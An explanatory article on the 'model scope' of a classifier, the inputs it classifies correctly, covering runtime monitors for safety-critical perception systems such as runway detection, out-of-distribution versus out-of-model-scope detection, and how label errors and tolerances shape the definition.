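# The model scope of a classifier: the set of inputs it gets right, and why it cannot be observed without ground truth

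## Classifiers, ground truth and runtime monitors

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns it to one class from a fixed list. Its model scope is the set of inputs it classifies correctly. The term comes from research on safety-critical machine learning, where engineers want a machine to act on a classifier's correct answers and discard the wrong ones. Engineers can tell whether an input belongs to this set only if they know its correct class, and they usually install a classifier because they have no other way of finding that out.

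A classifier is usually written as a function f that assigns each input x in the input space X to one of K classes. CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs used in much of this research, has ten classes, including cat, dog, truck, ship and frog. A CIFAR-10 classifier returns one of these ten classes for every image, even an image of a dinosaur. The ground truth of an input is its correct answer, and a prediction is right if it matches the ground truth.

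Developers train a neural network to classify images rather than writing the classification rule themselves. They collect training data, which are inputs paired with their ground truth labels, and adjust the network's numerical weights until its outputs match most of the labels. Then they run the trained network on test data, which are labelled inputs not used in training. The share it classifies correctly is its test accuracy. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) reports test accuracies for two common network designs, DenseNet and ResNet. They reach 93% and 92% respectively on CIFAR-10, 73% each on the harder CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 88% and 89% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

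### Finding a runway

An accuracy figure describes a model's performance on a whole test set, but a machine that acts on predictions has to deal with them one at a time. For example, *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works out a landing aircraft's position from a camera image in three stages. A neural network draws a box round the runway, a second stage finds the runway's corners inside the box, and a geometric calculation turns the corners into a position and orientation. If the box is wrong, the corners and the position estimate will be wrong too. Even small errors in the corners matter. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) notes that on a typical approach an error of more than two pixels in a corner may put the estimated position out by hundreds of metres.

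Ground truth for this task comes mostly from geometry and is not available to an aircraft in flight. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset of largely synthetic images, whose generator computes where the runway corners must fall in each image. Bougacha and colleagues found that the corner coordinates in an open database of the world's runways were usually off by a few metres, enough to make a label useless, so they recalibrated them separately for each source of images. They also used different airports for the training and test sets, so that no network could score well by having seen the same runway before.

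Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a small runway detector on 6,410 LARD images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. A detector returns a box as well as a class, so they needed a rule for when a box was correct. They counted a predicted box as a match if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the total area the two boxes covered. If the detector missed the runway, or drew a box that matched no runway, they counted the whole image as an error. The detector was wrong on about 20% of the images by this fairly strict rule.

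That 20% error rate is of little use to the crew of a particular aircraft, who cannot use it to determine whether the box on their current approach is right. It is an average over 2,212 images, about 447 of them errors, and it changes with the images. When Dario and colleagues added artificial fog to the same test images, the error rate rose to between 24% and 29%, depending on the fog's severity, and the heaviest sensor noise raised it to 82%.

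More testing would give a better estimate of the network's average accuracy, but it would not show whether the network is right about a particular image. Valentin and colleagues point out that aviation's software standard, DO-178C, already holds that testing alone cannot show the absence of errors. The aircraft also cannot simply rely on the network's own confidence. For *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), Valentin, Katz and colleagues built a network that attaches an uncertainty estimate to every runway corner it finds, but they warn that such a network may still be highly confident and badly wrong on images unlike its training data.

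### Accepting and rejecting predictions

Engineers therefore add a runtime monitor, a component that runs alongside the classifier and outputs 0 to accept a prediction or 1 to reject it. The monitor in the landing system of Valentin, Katz and colleagues finds the aircraft position that best explains the predicted corners, projects the known runway back into the image from that position, and rejects the prediction if the two sets of corners differ too much. The check needs no ground truth, but this also means it can accept wrong corners that still form the shape of a runway.

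The response to a rejection depends on the system. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), lists handing control back to a human driver, emergency braking and falling back on another sensor. Some of these carry their own risks. A human may take over too slowly, and an emergency stop on a motorway is dangerous.

A monitor can fail by accepting a wrong prediction, which reduces safety, or by rejecting a right one. Such a false alarm reduces availability, the system's readiness to deliver its service. Either failure is easy to avoid alone, by rejecting every prediction or by accepting every one. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) measured the trade-off in a driving simulator, where a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while the researchers injected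 faults into the camera image. Without a monitor, about 15% of the runs involved an accident. The monitor prevented half of those accidents but reduced availability, measured by how long the car kept moving, by 80%.

In some systems, reduced availability can compromise safety. Guerin and colleagues also studied a drone choosing a spot for an emergency landing, where rejecting a good spot can be dangerous because there may not be another.

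### Counting a monitor's mistakes

Dario and colleagues ran their runway detector with three monitors in series and kept a prediction only if none of them rejected it. Their results below are scaled to 100 images and rounded.

| | Detector wrong | Detector right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors reject | 10 | 31 | 41 |
| Monitors accept | 10 | 49 | 59 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The recall of a monitor is the share of the model's errors that it rejects, here 10 out of 20, or 50%. Its precision is the share of its rejections that really are errors, here 10 out of 41, or 24%. The false-positive rate is the share of correct predictions that it rejects, 31 out of 80, or 39%. (A detector has a precision and a recall of its own, 0.87 and 0.78 in this case, but those concern boxes and runways and have nothing to do with the monitor.)

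These results are weak. The monitors caught ten of the 20 errors by rejecting 41 images, and rejecting 41 at random would have caught about eight. The detector was still wrong on roughly one in six of the images they accepted, compared with one in five without any monitor. Some rejections of correctly handled images are deliberate, since one of the three monitors rejects any image taken outside the flight conditions for which the system is specified. Dario and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the availability they achieved is too low for safety-critical use.

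Accuracy is a poor way to score a monitor. In the table, the monitors make the right decision 59 times, by rejecting 10 errors and accepting 49 correct predictions. A monitor that never rejected anything would make the right decision 80 times, but its recall would be zero. Ferreira and colleagues warn more generally that accuracy misleads when one outcome is much more common than the other.

Most monitors compute a score for each prediction instead of producing a 0 or 1 directly. They reject the prediction when its score passes a threshold that an engineer sets. If higher scores mean more suspect predictions, a lower threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. The usual measure of the score itself, independent of any chosen threshold, is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible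 threshold. The area under it is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen wrong prediction as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one.

Pairing each of 20 errors with each of 80 correct predictions gives 1,600 pairs. If the error has the more suspect score in 1,360 of them, the AUROC is 0.85. A score unrelated to correctness gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1. Dang and colleagues caution that a high AUROC suggests a good threshold exists but does not ensure that it is easy to find.

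### Where the term comes from

The idea of letting a classifier withhold a prediction is decades old. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues trace it to 1970 in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), while *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes an optimal rule for rejecting inputs.

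In Chow's rule, an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a smaller loss c. If the most probable class has probability p, answering with that class has an expected loss of 1 − p, so answering is better than rejecting only when p is greater than 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes and c = 0.2, where the classifier answers when one class has a probability above 0.8 and otherwise rejects. The rule is optimal when the probabilities are the true ones, but a neural network only estimates them, and its estimate for a class can be high when the true probability is low.

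Later work on monitors relied heavily on the idea of a distribution, which describes how likely each possible input is. Researchers call an input in-distribution if they think it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they do not. An OOD input may be a novelty, meaning that its true class is not on the classifier's list, as when someone shows a frog to a cat-or-dog classifier. It may instead come from a covariate shift, a change such as blur or brightness that alters how the image looks but not its class.

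A monitor can be scored on whether it rejects the classifier's errors, or on whether it rejects inputs that are novel, shifted or tampered with, whether or not the classifier gets them right. Guerin and colleagues compared the two methods in August 2022 on a small CIFAR-10 network, using test images with altered brightness. They tested one monitor that used the classifier's own internal features and another that used features from a separate network. When scored on errors, the separate network's monitor caught more of them but wrongly rejected about 30% of all images, against 15% for the other monitor. When scored on altered images, it was much better at detecting them. The paper took no position on which scoring method was right.

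Three months later, in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, the same four researchers (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) observed that the literature used "unsafe data instances" in two senses: inputs from outside the training distribution, and inputs on which the monitored network makes an error. Detecting the first kind was already called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. For detecting the second, they coined "out-of-model-scope detection", where the scope is the set of inputs on which the network is correct. They argued that a monitor's real purpose is to detect errors and that OOD detection is a proxy for this. The paper appeared in the 2023 proceedings of AAAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence.

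The idea is older than the name. Several groups had already tested their monitors against a classifier's errors. Hendrickx and colleagues had described a perfect rejector as one that measures the gap between the model's output and the true output. They added that the true relation is unknown and that any real rejector can only approximate it.

Valentin and colleagues use the phrase differently in their 2026 landing paper. They call an image out-of-model-scope when the network has failed to pick out enough of the runway features that the task requires. The network may still give the correct answer for such an image by luck, and the image is then inside the model scope as Guérin and colleagues define it.

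## Defining the set of inputs a model gets right

Guérin and colleagues define the model scope for a task that has an input space X and an oracle function Ω. The oracle function is an idealisation. It returns the correct answer Ω(x) for every input x in X, whether or not anyone could work that answer out. The scope of a classifier f is then

D_f = {x in X : f(x) = Ω(x)}

The perfect monitor for f, written m*_f, accepts exactly these inputs:

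m*_f(x) = 0 if x is in D_f, and 1 if it is not

Out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection is the attempt to imitate m*_f. The definition does not restrict where an input comes from, how closely it resembles the training data, or how f arrives at its answer.

### An example with eight inputs

Suppose X consists of eight photographs. Photographs x1 to x4 show cats, and x5 to x8 show dogs. Classifier f gets x4 and x8 wrong, and classifier g gets x1 and x5 wrong.

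| Input | Ground truth | f | g | m*_f | m*_g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | cat | cat | dog | 0 | 1 |
| x2 | cat | cat | cat | 0 | 0 |
| x3 | cat | cat | cat | 0 | 0 |
| x4 | cat | dog | cat | 1 | 0 |
| x5 | dog | dog | cat | 0 | 1 |
| x6 | dog | dog | dog | 0 | 0 |
| x7 | dog | dog | dog | 0 | 0 |
| x8 | dog | cat | dog | 1 | 0 |

Reading down the columns gives

D_f = {x1, x2, x3, x5, x6, x7}

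D_g = {x2, x3, x4, x6, x7, x8}

Suppose an engineer has labels only for x2, x3, x6 and x7. Both classifiers get all four right, so the engineer can place those four in both sets. For the other four, the engineer can see that f and g disagree, but not which of them is wrong. The engineer would need the rest of the table's second column to complete the last two.

### The set and its probability

Accuracy is the probability that an input drawn from some distribution falls inside D_f. If all eight photographs are equally likely, f and g both have an accuracy of 75%. If x4 and x8 each turn up 35% of the time and the other six 5% each, f's accuracy drops to 30% and g's rises to 90%, although D_f and D_g are unchanged.

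Learning theorists have long drawn this distinction for the complement of the scope, which they call the error region. A set of class notes, *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009), defines the error region as the inputs on which the learned rule and the true rule disagree, and the error rate as the probability that an input falls in that region. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, study a toy problem in which the region can be written out. The inputs are strings of bits, and both rules have the form "certain bits are all 1". With three bits, suppose the true rule is "bits 1 and 2 are both 1" and the learned rule is "bits 1 and 3 are both 1". They disagree only on 110 and 101, so the error rate is 25% if all eight strings are equally likely. The region can be written out because the true rule is a known formula, and nobody has such a formula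 for recognizing cats.

An error rate also doesn't show where the errors lie. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) considers a model that misclassifies a fixed share of the points on a high-dimensional sphere, and analyzes the average distance from a point to the nearest error. This distance depends on the shape of the error set. It is greatest when the errors form a single cap, and smaller when errors covering the same share of the sphere are scattered.

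### Which inputs belong to X

Guérin and colleagues describe X only as the domain of the task. The widest choice of X is every array of pixels of the right size, since a neural network will accept them all. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, note that ordinary software such as a square-root function should raise an error when given a negative number, whereas an animal classifier given a picture of a car returns the name of an animal. But only a tiny fraction of all pixel arrays are meaningful pictures. For the rest, either Ω has no value and the definition cannot be applied, or the correct answer is "none of these" and a cat-or-dog classifier is wrong on nearly all of X.

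Riccio and Tonella use a narrower set of valid inputs, meaning those to which a human expert can confidently give one of the task's labels. A valid input need not be realistic, since a digitally altered dog may look very odd and still be plainly an animal. This restriction makes Ω well defined, but it excludes inputs that a monitor has to deal with. A frog is not a valid input for a cat-or-dog classifier, so it would lie outside X and m*_f would have no value for it. Guérin and colleagues evidently want the frog inside X, since they treat a novelty as an input on which f cannot be correct and which the perfect monitor therefore rejects. A frog x9 added to the eight photographs above would lie outside both D_f and D_g, and retraining could bring it in only if the developers also added a class.

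A third option is to include only the inputs the system will receive in use. Operators care most about this set, but they cannot list it in advance, and it changes when the system moves to a new place. Dario and colleagues partly adopt this approach. They draw the model scope entirely inside the specified operating conditions, reasoning that no other image should reach the model, but they acknowledge that the model may be right on some images outside those conditions.

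For judging a monitor, it seems best to let X contain every image the camera might deliver, including novel and damaged ones, and to let Ω return "none". This choice affects published figures. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet-1k, a standard test with a thousand classes. They found that 3.8% of the images show no object from these classes, and they exclude those images when they compute accuracy. The classifier EVA-02 scores 91.4% without those images and 87.9% with them in X, because every answer it can give for them is wrong.

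### What the correct answer is

Researchers who measure a model's errors compare f(x) with a recorded label, not with Ω(x). If someone mislabels x6 as a cat, f's answer of "dog" is still right and x6 is still in D_f, but the researchers count it as an error.

Such mistakes are common. Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the original ImageNet-1k validation labels are wrong, counting the images with no valid class. Under their new labels, which also allow several answers for an image, the accuracy of GPT-5.4 rose from 72.5% to 77.6% with no change to the model. EVA-02's accuracy moved by only 0.05 percentage points, but its measured scope changed much more. Their breakdown implies that at least 1,390 of its apparent errors were correct answers, and that nearly as many of its apparent successes were errors.

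Wrong labels are especially common among the images that models fail on. ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of difficult images, about half of them from ImageNet. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) checked 5,464 of the ImageNet images against the new annotations and found that 32% had no correct label. A developer who collects a model's apparent errors to study the edge of its scope will therefore collect many images that the model got right.

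Some images have no agreed label for a classifier to match. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues asked more than 2,500 people to sort the CIFAR-10 test images into the ten classes, and gathered 511,400 judgements, about 51 for each image. People mostly agreed. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) uses these judgements to score how uncertain each image's label is, and more than 80% of the images score below 0.1. But it also reports that the images classifiers get wrong have more uncertain labels than images picked at random, so it is less certain whether those images belong in D_f.

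Taking the majority vote as Ω formally defines the scope as the set of inputs on which the model agrees with most annotators, but these may not be the inputs it gets right. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that in fields such as medicine, where the "correct" answer is often a majority label, an expert may score no better than a random labeller when certainty in the labels is low. In that case, we can infer little about the model from a small measured scope.

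It can also be unclear whether a damaged image still belongs to its original class. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in steps and asked whether the most heavily brightened picture of a dog is still a dog. At that level, their network's accuracy had dropped from 94% to 38%, measured on the assumption that every picture keeps its original class.

Diochnos and colleagues distinguish three ways to judge a classifier's prediction on an altered input. Call the clear photograph x and the brightened one x′. A researcher can compare the prediction f(x′) with the old prediction f(x), with the old true class Ω(x), or with the true class of the altered picture, Ω(x′). Only the comparison with Ω(x′) matches the definition of D_f. All three comparisons have the same result if f was right about x and the alteration left the true class unchanged. Otherwise the results can differ. If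 an alteration changes the true class, a perfect classifier should change its answer, but comparison with f(x) or Ω(x) would count this as a failure.

Most experiments nevertheless use Ω(x), because it is the label available. Riccio and Tonella tested how safe this is by examining five programs that alter or generate images to make a classifier fail. All five assume that the new image keeps the label of the image it came from. Automated checks passed 84% of the generated images as valid, but the expected label was not always correct for the new image, so some of the "failures" may have been correct answers.

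The correct value of Ω(x′) depends on the task. If the task is to name what a person can see in the picture, a washed-out photograph of a dog has no class and every answer is wrong. If the task is to name what was in front of the camera, the correct answer is still "dog". Safety engineers will usually want an answer about the scene, because a runway is still there when fog hides it. When Dario and colleagues added artificial fog to their test images, they changed only the pixels. But an oracle that labels the scene may no longer be a function of the image, because two different scenes can produce the same pixels.

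### When an answer counts as correct

For a classifier with mutually exclusive classes, f(x) = Ω(x) needs no explanation. For many other tasks exact equality is too strict.

A network that predicts the position of a runway's corners will almost never return the exact coordinates, so D_f would be practically empty if only exact predictions counted as right. An engineer therefore has to choose a tolerance, which largely determines the size of the set. The landing network of Valentin and colleagues has a median error of 1.9 pixels on test images, and they warn of large position errors beyond two pixels. With a tolerance of two pixels, roughly half of the test images would be in the network's scope. The mean error is 4.4 pixels, so the predictions for some of the other images are far off.

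Object detection needs a rule for how much a predicted box must overlap the true box to count as right. Dario and colleagues require 70% overlap, which is stricter than the 50% usual in most applications. If the true box is 100 pixels wide and 20 high, and a predicted box of the same size lies 20 pixels too far to the right, the two share 1,600 pixels and together cover 2,400, an overlap of 67%. The prediction is therefore right under the 50% rule but wrong under the 70% rule.

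Dario and colleagues judge whole images, so a detector that finds the runway perfectly but also draws a spurious box in a field is wrong on that image. The detector gives each candidate box a confidence score and outputs only those above a cut-off, which Dario and colleagues set at 0.695. Whether the spurious box appears therefore depends on the cut-off. Moving the cut-off changes the output and D_f, so the cut-off is part of f, like the network's weights.

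Questions put to a language model often have many acceptable answers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, therefore treat a response as correct if it belongs to a set of correct answers. The definition of the scope can take the same form. If A(x) is the set of acceptable answers to x, then

D_f = {x in X : f(x) is in A(x)}

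In ordinary classification, A(x) contains one class. For a numerical task, it is a range of values, and for a novelty, it contains no output that f can produce.

Sometimes an authority supplies A(x). *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, has 95 questions (0.8% of its scored questions) for which the official key accepts more than one combination of options. For one question, either A, B, D and E or just B, D and E is correct. More often, nobody can list A(x) because the same answer can be worded in so many ways.

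Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem by offering a single correct option, but they also add the options to the input, so they measure the model's scope on a different task. Chandak and colleagues compared methods of grading a small language model on hard mathematics problems, scoring each method's agreement with the true grades on a scale where 1 is perfect. Multiple choice scored 0.26, mostly because the model chose the correct option for problems it could not solve without seeing the options. Agreement rose to 0.97 when a second small model compared free-form answers with a reference answer.

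Including more labels in A(x) can also make the scope less useful. The annotations of Volkov and colleagues list eight acceptable labels for an ImageNet photograph originally labeled "computer mouse", including "desk", "T-shirt" and "window shade". "Window shade" is a fair answer if the task is to name something in the picture, but it doesn't help a robot that is looking for the mouse.

Dario and colleagues first describe the scope as the inputs on which the model is "acceptably accurate or 'safe'", and later as those on which it is correct. If "acceptably accurate" means within a tolerance, A(x) covers it. It could also mean that the error rate is low enough, but an error rate is a property of a group of inputs, not of a single input. In *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers*, Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues (2023) define a region of this kind, a part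 of the input space where the number of misclassified inputs is probabilistically controlled. Such a region can contain errors. If the limit were 25%, all eight photographs in the example would qualify as a region for f, including x4 and x8, which f misclassifies. "Safe" differs from both readings, since many wrong answers do no harm.

### Inputs whose label is uncertain

A set of acceptable answers does not help when there is one right answer that the image fails to reveal. Suppose that a blurred photograph x could have come from a cat or a dog. The true class is then a random variable Y, and f's answer is right for some of the animals that could have produced the picture and wrong for others. The natural replacement for D_f is the set of inputs on which f is sufficiently likely to be right:

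D_f,δ = {x in X : P(Y = f(x) | x) ≥ 1 − δ}

Here δ is the chance of error the user will tolerate, between 0 and 1. If each input's label is certain, the probability is always 0 or 1 and the formula gives D_f again.

Suppose that 30 of 51 people call an image a cat and 21 call it a dog, and that these shares are the true probabilities. If f answers "cat", it has a 59% chance of being right, so the image is in the set for δ = 0.5 but not for δ = 0.1. No classifier's set includes the image for δ = 0.1, because no answer has a 90% chance of being right. In practice the probabilities are unknown. Peterson and colleagues propose estimating them from the distribution of human labels. This is reasonable for ordinary photographs, but the labels reflect what people see, and many people can make the same mistake.

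In *DOCTOR*, Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021) derive sets of this form by working out which inputs a monitor should accept. They write Pe(x) for the probability that f is wrong on x, which is 1 − P(Y = f(x) | x). The best monitor with access to all the probabilities would reject x whenever Pe(x) exceeds a threshold, so it would accept exactly the inputs in D_f,δ, with δ equal to the threshold. This rule resembles Chow's rule from 1970, with δ in place of the penalty for a rejection, but it applies to whatever answer f gives and not only to the most probable class.

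The threshold depends on how the designer weighs the two kinds of mistake. If the aim is to minimise the share of right answers rejected plus the share of wrong answers accepted, the threshold in Granese and colleagues' formula is the model's overall error rate. For a model that is wrong 20% of the time, the best monitor would reject any input with more than a 20% chance of error.

Even this monitor makes mistakes. If it accepts many images that each have a 10% chance of error, about a tenth of those answers will be wrong. Granese and colleagues prove that the share of wrong answers a monitor accepts and the share of right answers it rejects must add up to at least 1 minus the total variation distance between the distributions of inputs f gets right and inputs it gets wrong. This distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If every image's label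 is certain, no image can belong to both groups, so the bound is zero and a perfect monitor exists in theory. If labels are uncertain, the same image can appear in both groups, and no monitor that sees only the image can be perfect.

*STABLEVAL* (2026) estimates how reliable each annotator is, then gives each item an expected credit instead of a yes-or-no verdict when annotators disagree. This suits comparing AI systems, but a monitor still has to accept or reject, so it needs a threshold.

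### Competence

Rajendran and LeVine (2019), in *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation*, had already defined something very close to the model scope, which they called competence. An error function measures how far the model's output is from the truth, and the model is truly competent at x if its error there is below a tolerance. If the error is 0 for a right class and 1 for a wrong one, and the tolerance is between 0 and 1, f is competent at exactly the inputs in D_f. Other error functions cover numerical outputs, or tasks where the right class need only be among the model's top few. The error is infinite if the model cannot output the true class, so a model is never competent on a novelty.

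A model is either truly competent on an input or not, but determining which requires a label that is unavailable in use. Rajendran and LeVine therefore work with the probability that the error is below the tolerance, and call the model competent in a practical sense if this probability exceeds a second threshold. (They use δ for the tolerance on the error and ε for the threshold on the probability, so their δ is not the δ of D_f,δ.) This definition has the same form as D_f,δ, but they treat the error as random because the true labelling is unknown, even where an image has a definite class. In the eight-input example, f is definitely wrong on x4. Someone without the label might reasonably put the chance that f is right at 75%, and might revise this estimate after learning more, but D_f would stay the same.

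### Right answers for bad reasons

The scope D_f includes every input the model gets right, however it reached the answer. A classifier that has learned nothing and always answers "cat" has every cat picture in its scope. A coin toss between "cat" and "dog" would be right on about half of all cat and dog pictures, and once the tosses are fixed, those pictures form its scope. Rajendran and LeVine state explicitly that competence does not depend on why or how the model reached its decision.

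Real models also get answers right in dubious ways. Chandak and colleagues trained a language model to pick the correct option in multiple-choice tests without seeing the question. It scored 83% on the second version of TruthfulQA, where each question has two options and guessing would give 50%. On MMLU-Pro, with ten options, it scored 41%. All of those right answers count towards the model's scope on the test, even though it chose them from the options alone. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that sometimes wrote illogical steps when given hard competition mathematics problems and still reached the correct solution.

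Valentin and colleagues' definition is meant to account for this. It depends on whether the network has identified the task-relevant features its output relies on, such as runway edges and threshold markings for a landing system.

This approach has advantages because a monitor can inspect the inside of a network during flight without ground truth, and a certification reviewer can judge whether the features make sense. It also addresses a weakness of D_f as a target. When a network is guessing, there may be nothing in the image or the network that distinguishes its lucky guesses from its unlucky ones, yet OMS detection counts rejecting a lucky guess as a false alarm.

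The drawback of this definition is that the right features can be present when the answer is wrong. Valentin and colleagues tested their monitor on crops of runway images, some containing the runway and others cut so that all four of its corners lay outside the picture. The monitor separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.96, but they did not test whether it separated right predictions from wrong ones. All the crops that contained the runway counted as in scope, yet with a two-pixel tolerance the network is wrong on a good part of such images. The definition also requires deciding which features are relevant. Valentin and colleagues choose those that appear about equally often across four sources of images, and they note that this would go wrong if all four shared some irrelevant property, such as clear skies.

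Work by Diochnos and colleagues suggests another way to exclude lucky answers without looking inside the network, which is to require f to be right on x and on every input within some distance r of x. A lucky answer surrounded by errors would then not count. The resulting set may be far smaller than D_f. They prove that if a classifier of long n-bit strings is wrong on 1% of all strings, at least half of all strings lie within about 1.17√n bit changes of an error. For strings of 10,000 bits, this means that setting r to about 117 bit changes would shrink a scope covering 99% of the inputs to half of them or less. Their proof concerns evenly distributed bit strings and does not carry over to photographs.

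D_f suits a monitor that must decide whether to act on one prediction, because anyone with labelled data can check the decision against it without first defining what counts as a good reason for a prediction. It is a weaker guide to what the model will do on the next input, because it includes inputs the model gets right by luck, and luck, unlike a good reason, probably won't carry over.

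## How the set differs from the training distribution and the intended operating conditions

Engineers cannot list the members of D_f in advance, so they usually work with two sets they can at least describe. One is the in-distribution domain, D_ID, which Guérin and colleagues define as all inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. The other is the operational design domain (ODD), the operating conditions for which engineers design a system. A model can be wrong on inputs inside both sets and right on inputs outside both.

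The perfect OOD monitor, m*, accepts exactly the inputs in D_ID:

m*(x) = 0 if x is in D_ID, and 1 if it is not

Unlike m*_f, this monitor, m*, does not depend on the classifier. Two networks trained on the same data have the same m*, even if one has learned nothing and always outputs "cat". OOD detection is based on the idea that a trained network should do well on inputs like its training data and badly on others.

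The operational design domain (ODD) comes from the car industry, and the European aviation regulator, EASA, has adapted it to machine learning. It sets limits on conditions such as weather, geography and time of day. For the runway detector of Dario and colleagues, the ODD requires the aircraft to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and no more than 4 degrees to either side, with further limits on roll, pitch and yaw. The runway must have distinctive markings and be fully visible, in clear daylight. Position and attitude sensors can check most of these conditions without using the image.

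### The regions the three sets form

An input can be inside or outside each of the three sets, which gives eight combinations. Dario and colleagues reduce them to five by drawing both D_ID and D_f inside the ODD. The examples below are illustrative.

| Region | In the ODD | In D_ID | In D_f | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in-distribution | yes | yes | yes | An ordinary approach, runway found |
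| In-distribution error | yes | yes | no | An ordinary approach, runway missed |
| Correct generalisation | yes | no | yes | An overexposed image, runway found |
| OOD error | yes | no | no | An overexposed image, runway missed |
| ODD violation | no | not considered | not considered | An image taken five nautical miles out |

They place D_ID inside the ODD because developers generally collect training data to represent an ODD they have already specified, as safety authorities recommend. However, only 7,868 of their own 12,212 training images (64%) met the ODD's limits on position and attitude, and they removed the rest before training the detector.

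They place D_f inside the ODD because no other image should reach the model, but that is a rule about how to use the model, and it isn't part of the definition of D_f. If the detector draws the right box on an image taken at four nautical miles, which is outside the ODD, that image is in D_f. Images outside the ODD are common in their test set, and their figures imply that the detector was right on about 78% of them, compared with 80% of those inside. The restriction makes sense in a safety argument, because an airline may not use the system outside its specification however accurate it is there, but it is misleading about where this detector works.

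### Where the training distribution ends

Guérin and colleagues' first argument against OOD detection is that D_ID has no clear boundary. They illustrate this with a series of brightened CIFAR-10 images, classified by a ResNet-34 network. A brightness factor of 1 leaves an image unaltered. The last two columns show what a perfect OOD monitor would do with 100 images at each brightness level, depending on whether we count them as inside or outside D_ID.

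| Brightness factor | Accuracy | Right answers rejected if OOD | Wrong answers accepted if in-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.937 | 94 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.804 | 80 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.552 | 55 | 45 |
| 4 | 0.379 | 38 | 62 |

Accuracy falls at every step, but nothing in the series marks the point where the images stop being in-distribution. If the boundary lies just above factor 1, the perfect OOD monitor rejects a set of images that the network classifies with 80% accuracy. If it lies just above factor 3, the monitor accepts a set in which the network misclassifies 45% of the images.

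One could define a set of images as OOD when the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. With a level of 70%, the images at factors 1 and 2 would be in-distribution and those at factors 3 and 4 would be OOD. Guérin and colleagues accept that this definition is unambiguous once the level is set. But it depends on the network, and it applies to sets of images rather than single ones. For example, the network still classifies one of their images, a cat, correctly at factor 4. The definition could help an operator notice performance declining over time, but a monitor has to evaluate each image separately.

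Counting an image as in-distribution if it lies between training images does not help either. Guérin and colleagues cite Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), who found that in high-dimensional spaces even ordinary test images almost never lie within the region spanned by the training data. By this definition, only the training images themselves are unambiguously in-distribution. Wang and colleagues (2022) instead used human judgement to build an OOD set for ImageNet, selecting images that two annotators had independently labelled as OOD. Guérin and colleagues object that images people find difficult are not necessarily the ones a network finds difficult, and that the method leaves out the less clear cases.

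The boundary is clearest for new kinds of objects, such as a dinosaur, which is plainly out of distribution (OOD) for a CIFAR-10 classifier. But benchmark builders can mislabel images even in these cases. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports that one widely used benchmark included a class from the model's training data in its OOD set. Correcting this raised the measured AUROC from 0.326, well below chance, to 0.911.

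Researchers don't classify adversarial attacks, small and usually imperceptible changes meant to make a network fail, consistently either. Guérin and colleagues (2022) list them as one of the three kinds of OOD input in the literature, but Dario and colleagues (2026), who include three of the four researchers from the 2022 paper, treat them as a source of in-distribution errors.

*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024) similarly calls OOD detection "notoriously ill-defined", because earlier work tried to detect new classes while more recent work argues for detecting a model's failures. *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not* (Farquhar and Gal) separates four types of OOD data and warns that progress on one type can be mistaken for progress on all of them. A survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), leaves the choice of distribution to the application, but also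 defines OOD inputs as those to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". "Cannot" depends on the model, which brings this definition close to D_f, while "does not want to" depends on the developer's intentions, much as the ODD does.

### Testing a perfect OOD detector

Guérin and colleagues also argue that D_ID and D_f would differ even if everyone agreed on a boundary for D_ID. A perfect OOD monitor would still reject correct answers outside D_ID and accept errors inside it. Their ResNet-34 makes such errors even on its training set, where it misclassifies 127 of the 50,000 images.

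Averly and Chao (2023) take the same position in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, where they call it "model-specific" OOD detection. They call the correctly classified inputs the acceptance region. They also show what each older approach assumes about the classifier. Accepting every in-distribution image and rejecting every covariate-shifted one is ideal only if the classifier is right on every in-distribution image and wrong on every shifted one. Accepting both kinds is ideal only if the classifier is right on all of them.

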